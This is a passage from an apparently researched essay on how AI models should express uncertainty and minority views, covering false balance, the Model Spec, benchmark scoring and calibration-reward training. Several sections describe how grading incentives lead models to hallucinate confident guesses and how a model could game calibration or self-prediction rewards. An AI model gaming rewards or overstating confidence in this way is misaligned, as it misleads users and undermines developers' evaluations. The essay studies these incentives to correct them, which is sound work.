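Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was 40.9% when people saw arguments on both sides and 47.3% when they saw no explanation. Arguments on one side mostly made people accept answers more often. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted more right answers than those who saw no explanation, and fewer wrong answers than any other group. A fifth group, which saw a summary of the model's reasoning, showed a similar but smaller shift, accepting 66.0% of right answers and 51.0% of wrong ones.

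The evidence for this pattern is thin. Each percentage for right or wrong answers rests on about 100 judgements, so the difference between 46.9% and 54.2% is about seven judgements and could easily be due to chance. The paper reports no significance tests for its main results. The full reasoning also led to just as many correct judgements overall, so the case for two-sided arguments depends on wrong acceptances being worse than wrong rejections. Two-sided arguments may also unsettle people who already know the answer. Among participants who said they knew it, 61.5% of judgements were correct with arguments on both sides and 80.0% with the answer alone, although few participants said this.

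### Order, length and fluency

In Lee and colleagues' experiment, people were less likely to get the main answer right when the wrong passage came first. A reply should therefore normally begin with the dominant answer, even when it lists others. Showing sampled replies in the order the model generated them doesn't ensure that the dominant answer comes first.

Length is harder to get right. If a reply gives 1887 and 1889 equally long paragraphs, a reader may well conclude that the two dates are about equally likely. Two studies support this only indirectly, because neither varied the space given to a minority answer. Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them judge whether it was right. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people followed an AI's predictions more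 often when the predictions came with a neutral explanation, with no significant change in accuracy.

An unlikely answer sometimes needs more words than a likely one, so giving each answer space in proportion to its probability would not solve the problem. If someone has a sore calf, the reply can simply recommend rest for a strain, but it needs to list the warning signs of a possible blood clot and say where to go for help. The reply should state the odds before the details: "This is most likely a strain, but there is about a 1 in 20 chance of a clot, so check for the following." The reader then knows why the less likely cause gets the longer passage.

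Fluent writing gives a minority answer undeserved support in the same way. A language model can write an equally polished case for 1887, 1889 or 1923, and some participants in Lee and colleagues' study chose between conflicting passages based on which seemed more logical or fluent. An argument's worth depends on its facts, so presenting arguments for different answers works best when each one cites something the user can check, such as the date of the newspaper.

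Readers can also miss an alternative that gets too little emphasis. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) had people rate the accuracy of statements before and after reading a model's response to them. Some responses disputed a false statement only indirectly or mixed the correction with agreement. Most forms of pushback did not reliably convey that the statement was inaccurate. If a model writes three admiring sentences about an 1887 landmark and then adds that "some accounts differ," the engraver may learn almost nothing from the caveat.

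### Which format suits which doubt

When there are two rival answers, as with the building, the best default is to give the dominant answer with rough odds and name the alternative: "Probably 1887 (about 70%), but possibly 1889." This takes seconds to read and, unlike an unranked list, shows which answer is more likely. The percentages should be based on how often the model has been right on similar questions.

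A broader answer is better when the candidates are close together and the user doesn't need precision. It also suits cases like Valdivia, where listing ten dates would be tedious and none deserves to be singled out. It is a poor choice when the candidates are far apart. If the model's two candidates are 1887 and 1923, answering "between the 1880s and the 1920s" hides those specific dates from the user.

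An unranked list is right when several answers are valid, such as the year a building was finished and the year it opened. Percentages would confuse readers there. The same is true of some requests for advice. Swoopes and colleagues' participants welcomed variety more in suggestions about work-life balance than in answers to the logic puzzle.

Arguments for and against an answer are most useful when the user can judge them, as with a proof or a disputed reading of a document. Conformal sets suit organisations that repeatedly make the same kind of decision from a fixed list of options, such as a clinic that sorts photographs of skin conditions. These organisations can collect calibration data, train their staff and check whether coverage stays at the intended level, whereas someone who asks a chatbot one question cannot.

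These recommendations combine results from separate experiments with a good deal of reasoning, because no experiment compared all six formats on the same questions. Most of the experiments also measured accuracy or attitudes rather than the consequences of mistakes, so they provide little evidence about unlikely but dangerous alternatives like the clot. A better test would show the same set of answers in each format to people who have something at stake and can check the answers. It would then count the wrong dates they cut and the needless calls they made to the archive.

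## Minority views among experts and the public

In the building example so far, 1889 had a 19% share because 19 of the model's 100 replies gave that year. Suppose now that 100 historians have published a date for the building, with 81 favouring 1887 and 19 favouring 1889. The share for 1889 is still 19%, but it now counts historians instead of replies. Neither share is the probability that the building dates from 1889.

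### What a share of supporters shows

When 81 historians favour 1887 and 19 favour 1889, the strength of the majority's case depends on whether they reached their views independently. If each historian examined the evidence separately and had a 60% chance of picking the right year, each one shifts the odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, towards the year they picked. The majority's 62 extra supporters then put the odds at 1.5⁶², or about 80 billion to one, in favour of 1887. If instead the 81 all copied one guidebook and the 19 all copied one newspaper, there are only two independent sources, and the odds are even if both are equally reliable. If only the 19 have read the builders' accounts, 1889 may be the better answer.

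The share also depends on how a survey asks the question. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* discusses a survey in which only 78% of scientists in Argentina agreed that a virus causes COVID-19. The researchers thought the survey's phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" might have set too high a standard, especially because the invitation came from someone who introduced herself as a philosopher. They emailed 577 scientists a version that said scientific evidence shows the cause is a virus. Of the 143 who replied, 142 agreed and one was neutral. A chatbot that relied on the first survey could have reported a large dissenting minority that hardly existed.

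A reply about the building should therefore state the share of historians who hold each view separately from the model's own confidence: "Most historians date it to 1887, but about a fifth argue for 1889 because of a newspaper report. I think 1887 is about 90% likely." The share of historians needs a source. If nobody has counted them, the model can't honestly be more precise than "most" and "a few".

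### Facts, disputes and values

What a model should do with a minority view depends on the kind of question.

| Kind of question | Example | Treatment of a minority view |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Do vaccines cause autism? | Give the answer, and explain why the other view is wrong if the user is likely to meet it |
| Live expert dispute | Would a higher minimum wage cost jobs? | Describe the main positions, the evidence for each and roughly how many experts hold it |
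| Value disagreement | Should euthanasia be legal? | Give the best case for each major position, without odds |

If 60% of people want euthanasia to be legal, that doesn't mean there is a 60% chance that it should be. Some philosophers assign probabilities to moral claims, but they don't get them by counting how many people agree.

Many political questions combine facts and values. Whether to raise the minimum wage depends partly on how many jobs a rise would eliminate, which economists can study, and partly on how much those jobs matter compared with better pay for everyone else. A comment on *On OpenAI's Model Spec* recommends that models separate the two and lean towards advice of the form "if X is what you value then do Y". This would stop a model from treating a factual claim as a matter of taste just because the topic is political.

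People can also disagree about whether a question is settled. Someone who thinks vaccines cause autism will say the question is still open. A reasonable test is whether specialists are still producing results that could change the answer, as they are on the minimum wage but not on vaccines and autism.

### What equal room does to readers

*False balance* means presenting positions as comparably supported when the evidence strongly favours one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) traces it to journalists trying to be fair by presenting both sides, an approach that works for opinions but that they also apply to facts.

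The best-known examples come from climate coverage. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff (2004) found that about 53% of 636 articles published in four major American newspapers between 1988 and 2002 gave roughly equal attention to human and purely natural explanations of global warming. According to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, about 97% of publishing climate scientists accept that humans are causing the warming, but recent studies put the public's estimate of that figure at 57 to 67%. Newspapers may not be the main reason for this underestimate. The same paper also blames campaigners who pose as experts. Many of the 105 signatories of the 1995 Leipzig Declaration, for example, worked in unrelated fields, and 12 denied having signed.

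Northwestern University (2022) reported a study in which both-sides coverage led audiences to doubt a scientific consensus. Readers might do so only because they haven't been told how many experts are on each side. To rule this out, Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, gave every participant a table with the full count. Depending on the experiment, the table showed how many critics liked a film or how many economists agreed with a statement about policy. Some participants saw only the table, while others also read one real comment from each side and knew how Koehler had chosen the comments.

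People who read the comments distinguished less clearly between topics on which experts largely agreed and those on which they were divided, and saw less agreement overall. On economic questions with a strong consensus, they were less likely to think that experts agreed enough to guide government policy. Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance* reports that about a third fewer people saw a consensus.

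For the films, Koehler usually took the most positive and most negative review excerpts available, so readers could reasonably infer that the critics felt strongly. They had no reason to infer that more critics disliked the film than the table showed. Koehler cites other studies in which articles that gave space to the supposed link between vaccines and autism led readers to think experts disagreed more, but Corbett and Durfee (2004) found no reliable effect from adding a dissenting expert's comments to a news story.

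Koehler suggests several explanations without testing them. One is that people find it hard to discount a vivid comment even when they know someone picked it to represent a small minority. Another is that seeing two sides may lead people to picture opinion as split in two, which pulls their estimates towards 50%. If either explanation is right, a chatbot that reports "81 of 100 historians favour 1887" and then gives each year its own paragraph may leave the engraver thinking that historians are more evenly divided than they are.

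### Saying where the evidence lies

The usual remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting, which presents conflicting views along with where most experts stand. The University of Waterloo's *Why People Are Confused About What Experts Really Think* reports that the BBC has adopted it. Koehler's results show that even an exact count doesn't fully cancel the effect of two opposing comments. Every participant saw the count, so the results don't rule out that it helped. People who read only the comments might have done much worse.

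Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, compared two ways of conveying the weight of evidence. In three preregistered experiments, 887 people read about a vaccine for an invented disease, then watched a mock television debate about it. Some versions had three advocates of vaccination and three opponents, while others had five advocates and one opponent. The 5–1 line-up gave no detectable protection against the opponents' arguments, even when all the guests spoke. In two of the experiments, some participants read an explanation of false balance before the debate. The explanation reduced the damage to their attitudes and willingness to get vaccinated, whether or not an advocate answered the opponent.

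A chatbot answer with four paragraphs for the consensus and one against it resembles the 5–1 panel. A sentence explaining why the minority view appears at all, such as "I'm describing this argument because you asked about it, but nearly all the evidence is against it," is closer to the warning. These comparisons are extrapolations, because Schmid and colleagues measured attitudes to a vaccine rather than estimates of expert agreement. They also caution that the warning may work best on highly educated people such as students.

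Knowing what experts think doesn't necessarily change what people believe. *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* lists several studies in which messages about the climate consensus had no effect on beliefs or on support for climate policies, though it doesn't try to weigh all the research. That result would be a failure for a campaign, but a chatbot asked "What do climate scientists think?" succeeds if the user learns the right answer, whatever they then conclude.

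### Attention in proportion

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec addresses disagreement in the section "Assume an objective point of view". On factual questions, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, it should generally describe laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong. Where there are several significant views, it should present the strongest arguments for each and allot attention to them "proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support".

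The section also forbids false neutrality on questions that have no valid opposing view. If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the approved reply is "Yes, of course they should!" Calling this a complex question with many perspectives violates the rule.

One of the approved replies shows how an answer to a question about values can create false balance. When a user asks whether to tax the wealthy more, the model gives a paragraph of benefits and a similar paragraph of drawbacks, including that higher taxes could discourage investment and drive money abroad. The size of those effects is a factual question on which economists have evidence, but the reply only lists them as drawbacks. A more useful reply would give the range of estimates and then leave the choice to the user.

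In tests, models seem to make the opposite mistake at least as often. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) examined how three models respond to users who are sceptical of science. It found almost no false balance, and scepticism didn't increase it. One Llama model used about three times as much language asserting the consensus when the user was sceptical. Such language may be accurate, but it gives the user no new evidence. In *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026), the prompt told models to answer yes or no, and they nearly always did. At most 11% of replies in any condition were balanced, mainly on abortion and LGBT rights. The paper interprets this pattern as a sign that developers can hard-code balanced answers, but ordinary training could also produce it.

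Wikipedia has a similar rule, called *due weight*. Articles should cover the significant viewpoints in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources. Popularity among the public or Wikipedia's editors doesn't affect this weight. A view with only a handful of supporters belongs, if anywhere, in an article about that view. The policy's example is the article on the Earth, which doesn't mention modern support for the idea that the Earth is flat.

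OpenAI's rule is less definite because it names two measures but doesn't specify how to combine them or whose acceptance counts. Suppose 10% of the public hold a view that has a 0.1% chance of being true. Averaging the two figures gives the view about 5% of the reply, or 15 words in 300. Multiplying them, doing the same for the opposing view, and rescaling so the two shares total 100% gives it about 0.01%, or less than one word.

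As in the blood clot example, the less likely view may need more words. Many parents believe that sugar makes children hyperactive, although controlled trials have generally found no such effect, and a good reply may spend most of its words explaining why the belief seems true at birthday parties. It makes more sense to keep a reply proportionate in how much support it implies for each view than in how many words it gives each one.

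A view can also have stronger evidence than its number of supporters suggests. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, while most specialists blamed acid and stress. Marshall and Warren were right, and won a Nobel Prize in 2005. A chatbot in 1984 would have given their theory a line at most if it counted supporters, and more if it looked at the evidence, though the case was still far from complete.

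*A dangerous balancing act* argues that science is not a popularity contest and quotes the journalist Boyce Rensberger, who said that balance means "apportioning weight according to the balance of evidence". That is the right aim, but somebody has to judge the evidence. Wikipedia relies on published sources because it can't trust anonymous volunteers to tell a real discovery from a quack cure. Under its rule, Marshall and Warren's ulcer discovery would have had to wait until it appeared in journals and textbooks. A model may judge evidence better than a volunteer, but users can't easily check its judgement. When the level of support for a view doesn't match the evidence, the model can report both: "Most specialists reject this, but nobody has explained the biopsy results in another way."

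### What a model should have said about 3SUM

John Stuart Mill gave the classic defence of minority opinions in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that an unpopular opinion may be true or partly true, and that even a false one reminds people why they hold the right one. An example of an overturned consensus came from computer science in October 2026.

The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The textbook method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers. All-pairs shortest paths, which asks for the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, takes about *n*³. Decades of work had barely improved on these times, and many researchers adopted the hypotheses that no method could lower either exponent. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) refuted both in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's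 model Claude discovered the algorithm, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened.

If a student had asked a chatbot in September 2026 whether 3SUM has a method with a lower exponent, the best reply would have been something like "Nobody knows of one, and researchers in this field usually assume that none exists, but there is no proof." That was accurate at the time, and writing it didn't require foreseeing the discovery. "No" would have been false, and it would have been overconfident even if the hypothesis had been true, because nobody had proved it. "Experts are divided" would also have misled the student, since the hypothesis was a standard working assumption.

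If the student had asked for odds, the model would have had to judge how strongly the decades of failure counted against a better algorithm. Suppose it began with a 20% chance that one exists. If researchers would have had an 80% chance of finding it by then, their failure lowers the figure to about 5%. If they would have had only a 30% chance, the figure falls only to about 15%. This algorithm was hard to find. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had already tried similar approaches without success, and the one that worked depends on special properties of an algebraic identity published in 1981. Counting the experts who accepted the hypothesis would have added little, because they were all relying on much the same record of failure, like the historians who copied one guidebook.

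The student would probably have seen the hypothesis used as a condition, as in "If the 3SUM hypothesis holds, this geometry problem takes about *n*² steps." Researchers had proved many such statements, which are still true. A model that left out the "if" would have replaced a theorem with a claim that is no longer supported.

Whether to mention the doubt depended on who was asking. For a list of a billion numbers, *n*^1.9992 is less than 2% smaller than *n*², even before counting the new method's overheads, so a programmer lost nothing by hearing only about the standard method. A doctoral student choosing a research topic would have wanted to know that the question was open.

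Defenders of the consensus can fairly reply that people remember the dissenters who turned out to be right. If minority views on settled questions are right 1% of the time, a model that mentions one in each of 1,000 replies will mention 10 true views and 990 false ones. The 3SUM hypothesis was an explicit conjecture, not a settled result, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams write, "The hypotheses were made to be tested." Its refutation is a reason to label conjectures as conjectures, but it doesn't support the claim that vaccines cause autism.

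### One adviser for millions of people

Dissent can be useful even when it is wrong. Charlan Nemeth and Joel Wachtler (1983) asked people to look for figures hidden in patterns. People found more correct figures that nobody had pointed out when unusual suggestions came from a minority of their group than when the same suggestions came from a majority.

A chatbot that gives only majority views could make such dissent rarer. If students learned the building's date from 100 historians who taught their own views, about 19 in 100 would hear 1889. If they all asked one chatbot that gave only the majority date, 1887, none would. Asking a second chatbot may not help, since models tend to give the same answers. Some of those students will later write about the building, and a survey will count them as further supporters of 1887, although they have added no evidence.

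This is a good argument for mentioning the minority view, but not for giving it equal space. The sentence "About a fifth of historians say 1889" keeps readers aware of the view and takes two seconds to read.

### Representing a range of opinion

No proof will settle disagreements about values, and some researchers want models to represent the range of opinion on them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways to do this. An *Overton* pluralistic reply covers all the reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions the public finds acceptable. A *steerable* model adopts a particular perspective on request. A *distributional* model gives each answer about as often as a given population does.

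Distributional answering suits researchers who want to simulate a survey, but it serves individual users badly because each hears only one side. A model can instead state the percentage of people who hold each view, preferably from an actual poll. In Liu and colleagues' study, models' own estimates of these percentages were slightly too even, which tends to make rare opinions look more common than they are.

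For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked 1,209 Americans how well replies from eight models to 60 questions represented their views. A model's Overton score is the share of distinct viewpoints whose holders felt represented, and the models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1. A reply that scored 1 might be too long to read. The measure also rewards a model for making a group feel represented even if the group's view rests on a factual mistake, so it is better suited to questions about values, such as euthanasia, than to factual questions about vaccines.

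Steering raises the question of who chooses the perspective. OpenAI lets developers build a chatbot that argues against affirmative action, and admits that users may not know about the instruction. The October 2026 Spec keeps objectivity as a strong default. Users and developers can still ask for a particular perspective, but Newsroom America reports that the model should not infer one from a guess about what they want to hear. In an example that thezvi quotes, a user who once said "I'm a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision limiting the power of federal agencies. The approved reply gives both the supporters' and the critics' reading. A reply slanted towards Democrats is rated bad, because the user didn't request slanted news by naming their party.

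The public can also help decide how a model should handle disagreement. OpenAI surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide for *Collective alignment* (2025), compared their views on model behaviour with its Model Spec, and changed some rules where the two differed. A survey of that size would include only about ten people from a group that makes up 1% of the population, so it provides little evidence of what small minorities want, even though they have the most to lose from a default that suits everyone else.

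## How scoring and training shape what models say

A company can publish a rule that its model should write "Probably 1887, possibly 1889", but the model learns how to reply from the scores it receives in training. Developers also compare versions of a model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and have a reason to release the version that scores best. If the scores favour answers that leave out uncertainty, models will tend to leave it out despite the published rules.

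### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. Suppose the model's shares are accurate, so 1887 has a 72% chance of being right. "1887" then scores 0.72 points on average, and "I don't know" scores nothing. "Probably 1887, possibly 1889" also averages 0.72 if the grader marks only the first year, but may score nothing if the grader requires a single answer. To maximize its score, a model should therefore leave out the hedge and the alternative, and answer even when its best guess has a 1% chance of being right.

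*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that under such grading, abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the answer. The paper argues that this is a main reason models still hallucinate (state plausible falsehoods). Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it reviews give no credit for "I don't know".

The exception is WildBench, where a language model rates replies to real users' requests out of ten. Even there, a guess may score higher than an admission of uncertainty. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that WildBench's instructions assign 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, but 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors.

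The same paper compares two OpenAI models on the hard factual questions of SimpleQA.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini's accuracy is nearly 5 points higher than GPT-5-mini's, but it makes almost four times as many errors. The last row shows that GPT-5-mini mostly declined questions it would have got wrong. When it could decline, it got 43% of its answers right. Telling it to guess added about 62 answers per 100 questions, of which only about 6 were right.

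### Penalties for wrong answers

Some human exams discourage guessing by deducting points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose doing the same for models and stating the penalty in the question. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*). If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

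*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The table applies this to the building.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty | Expected score for "1887" | Better reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.72 | "1887" |
| 50% | 1 | 0.44 | "1887" |
| 75% | 3 | −0.12 | "I don't know" |
| 90% | 9 | −1.80 | "I don't know" |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty at 75% as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 paper.)

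To see whether penalties would change which techniques developers adopt, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way of reducing errors. The model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges that the answers disagree. The table shows average SimpleQA scores before and after adding this check.

| Model | No penalty | Unstated penalty of 1 | Stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
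| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check raises every model's score when errors are penalized but lowers every score when they aren't, so a developer who wants to top a leaderboard that has no penalty would drop it. The middle column shows that the check raises scores even when the penalty is unstated, though Kalai and colleagues present the results as a case for stating it. Stating the penalty did help the models judge when to answer, since all four scored higher without the check once they knew the penalty. It also avoids an argument over which penalty is fair, because a model can adjust to whatever penalty it is given.

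The models did not adjust enough to the stated penalties. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

Some newer tests penalise confident errors. AA-Omniscience deducts points for wrong guesses, ConfidenceBench grades the stated probability, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, reports a calibration error but uses accuracy as its main measure. Kalai and colleagues argue that special tests for hallucination will have little effect while the best-known benchmarks still reward guessing. Their review of those benchmarks dates from June 2025, so it doesn't cover later changes.

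Even the net score favours a flat "1887", which earns 0.44 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Scoring that allows only right, wrong and no answer also has no category for "Probably 1887, possibly 1889". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that benchmarks should eventually handle hedges, and that real users rarely state a threshold.

Better accuracy won't make the problem go away. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, notes that no model could find the answers to some questions, however large it is or well it searches.

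### Rewarding an accurate statement of confidence

A *proper scoring rule* grades stated probabilities so that people get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The first stage of a language model's training uses one. The model's penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the text that came next. Over many examples, the penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies.

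Pretraining makes the model's probabilities fairly well calibrated, but it doesn't prevent false statements. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model has learned what birthdays look like, but it can't work out a particular person's birthday from a pattern, so it spreads its probability over many dates and sampling picks one.

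Later training often makes a model's calibration worse. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and much less so afterwards, according to OpenAI charts reprinted by Kalai and colleagues. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many replies, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, expressing doubt does not raise the score, so training does not encourage it.

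Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the score so that it does. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, has the model reason, answer, analyse its own uncertainty and then state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²,

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward works out as

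*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second term is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability. A model that answers "1887" with a confidence of 0.72 scores 0.72², or about 0.52, while one that states a confidence of 1 scores 0.44. The first term is largest for the most likely answer, so the model can't gain by switching to a less likely answer whose probability is easier to estimate. Answering "1889" with a confidence of 0.19 scores only 0.04.

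Other obvious rewards lack this property. If the reward were squared error alone (the Brier score), the model could earn a perfect score by saying with zero confidence that the building dates from the year 3000. Adding a point for correctness fixes this for the Brier score but not for the logarithmic rule, whose penalties have no upper limit. With that point and a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer at 50% confidence has an expected reward of −0.19, while a deliberately absurd answer at 0% confidence earns 0. The absurd answer earns more whenever the best honest answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right.

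Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They also tested it on six other sets of questions, including trivia, science and mathematics. The table gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

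| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other tests | Calibration error on other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Training with the calibration reward barely reduced accuracy and nearly eliminated calibration error on the kind of question the model had trained on. The model's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 69% of the time, compared with 50%, the same as guessing, after training with the right-or-wrong reward. On unfamiliar tests, calibration error was still large after training with the calibration reward, at 21 points. Training with the right-or-wrong reward raised the error above its level before training.

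Part of the improvement came from having the model write out its doubts. But when Damani and colleagues asked the model trained on the ordinary reward to do the same, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained on the calibration reward had an error of 0.09 even without writing out its doubts. Prompting a model to think about uncertainty is therefore much less effective than rewarding calibration.

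In mathematics, the calibration reward cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged. A variant first trained to imitate written analyses of uncertainty was slightly better calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% without this step.

This reward requires questions with known answers, which are expensive to collect, and many of the questions users ask have no known answer. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) train without known answers. They ask a model "Is this answer correct?" and measure the probability it gives to the word "True", which is usually better calibrated than the confidence it states. They then train the model to state a confidence closer to that probability. In four small models, this reduced calibration error by 56 to 78%. The approach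 depends on the model giving "True" a lower probability when its answer is wrong, so it should help least with errors that the model makes confidently and repeatedly.

### Training a model to give several answers

A calibrated "1887, 72%" still leaves out 1889. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to lists. Its prompt tells the model to propose several possible answers, think separately about why each could be right or wrong, and output exactly *K* distinct answers (three in the main experiments), each with a confidence. The reward is the number of correct answers on the list minus the average squared error of the confidences. A list with duplicates earns nothing. When only one answer can be right, the model also loses a separate reward for following the required format if its confidences add up to more than 100%.

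The confidences matter because rewarding a list for containing any correct item encourages models to pad it. For the building, "1887" earns 0.72 on average, "1887 or 1889" earns 0.91, and each further year adds a little more, so the longest list allowed scores best. Fixing the length at three limits the padding, and grading the confidences penalizes a model for overstating its confidence in filler. Suppose each item earns the reward for a single answer, *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². A year with a 3% chance of being correct adds 0.0009 if the model labels it 3%, but loses 0.089 if the model labels it 33% to make it look like a serious candidate.

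Adding unlikely answers does not lower a model's score if their stated probabilities are accurate. A developer could hide these answers from the user or subtract a penalty from the score for each answer listed. A penalty of 0.01 would remove every year with a probability below 10% but keep 1889, which adds 0.036 to the score. Puri and colleagues did neither, so their model gives three answers even when it has high confidence in only one.

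Researchers trained Qwen3 8B separately on medical diagnosis, questions with missing information, and short programming tasks. The table compares three samples from a model trained to give one answer with a single list from a model trained to give three answers. Both models were trained with calibration rewards.

| | Diagnosis | Missing information | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (correct answers found) | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.89 → 1.38 |
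| Top answer right | 55% → 43% | 17% → 19% | 27% → 48% |
| Calibration error of top answer | 0.02 → 0.01 | 0.13 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.37 |
| Tokens used | 1,378 → 510 | 1,782 → 622 | 518 → 251 |

The lists contained more correct answers on all three tasks and used less than half the text. Separate samples from the single-answer model repeated much of the same reasoning and often the same answer. In diagnosis, only half of its answers were distinct. Asking that model for three diagnoses at once, without retraining, lowered coverage to 0.49, so the improvement did not come from the prompt alone.

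Although the method improved diagnosis, its top answer was right 12 percentage points less often. A patient who reads only the first line would be worse off with the list. Puri and colleagues include this among the method's limitations.

The model was poorly calibrated on questions with missing information because it tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, even though only 27% of the lists contained the right answer. It should have left most of the probability for answers it hadn't named, just as "another year (9%)" leaves some in the building example. The reward favoured doing this, but training didn't overcome the habit.

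Readers could also easily misunderstand the model's percentages. In one of the paper's cases, a 61-year-old man is coughing up blood and has chest pain and a fever. The model gives pulmonary embolism 45%, pneumonia 35% and tuberculosis 20%. The answer key lists nine conditions that a doctor should consider, including pneumonia and tuberculosis but not pulmonary embolism. Since the reward treats every condition in the key as correct, a calibrated "35%" would be the chance that pneumonia belongs on that list. A patient would almost certainly read it as the chance of having pneumonia. The reward also gives equal credit for all nine conditions, so it doesn't encourage the model to include a rare but dangerous one.

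### Training a model to predict its own answers

Calibration rewards compare a model's statements with the facts. A developer who wants faithfulness has to compare those statements with the model's other answers instead. Kirchhof and colleagues trained a model to summarise its own samples, but this barely worked on new questions. Researchers have since tried narrower forms of self-prediction.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) introduces a benchmark of nine such tasks. In one, a model estimates how often its replies to a prompt would have a certain feature, and the researchers check the estimate against a sample of its replies. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that its solution to a programming problem would use any of a list of common functions, but only one of its five solutions did. It had considered the alternative used in the other four but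 dismissed it as rare. In the building example, the equivalent would be a model estimating that it would answer 1889 in 2 out of 100 replies when the real figure is 19.

In another task, models predict whether a change to the prompt would change their answer. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a simple arithmetic problem. When the researchers inserted a misleading statement, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine of ten trials and Gemini in all ten. Both had predicted the statement would make no difference.

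Raw scores on such tasks can make a model look better than it is. If changes to the prompt alter a model's answer only 5% of the time, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measure how far a model beats a simple rule of this kind. Current models beat it overall, but not by much, and stronger models do not always do better.

Zeng and colleagues recorded how a model behaved on prompts from about 100 datasets and trained it by rewarding it for predicting that behaviour. This improved overall self-prediction in three families of open models, with some transfer to tasks outside the training. Tests across different models suggested that a model may be learning how language models in general tend to behave, rather than using special access to its own workings. The source of the improvement matters little to a user who wants to know what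 else the chatbot might have said, as long as the prediction is right.

Training a model to predict its own answers could also give it a bad incentive to change those answers to match its predictions. For example, it can make "I would answer 1887 every time" true by never answering 1889. Zeng and colleagues mostly recorded the model's behaviour before training began. They did this to save computing time, but it also prevents the model from earning rewards by becoming more predictable.

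Chen and colleagues treat calibration as another form of self-description, in which the model predicts how well it will do on a question. But they note that grading this prediction requires an outside source of truth.

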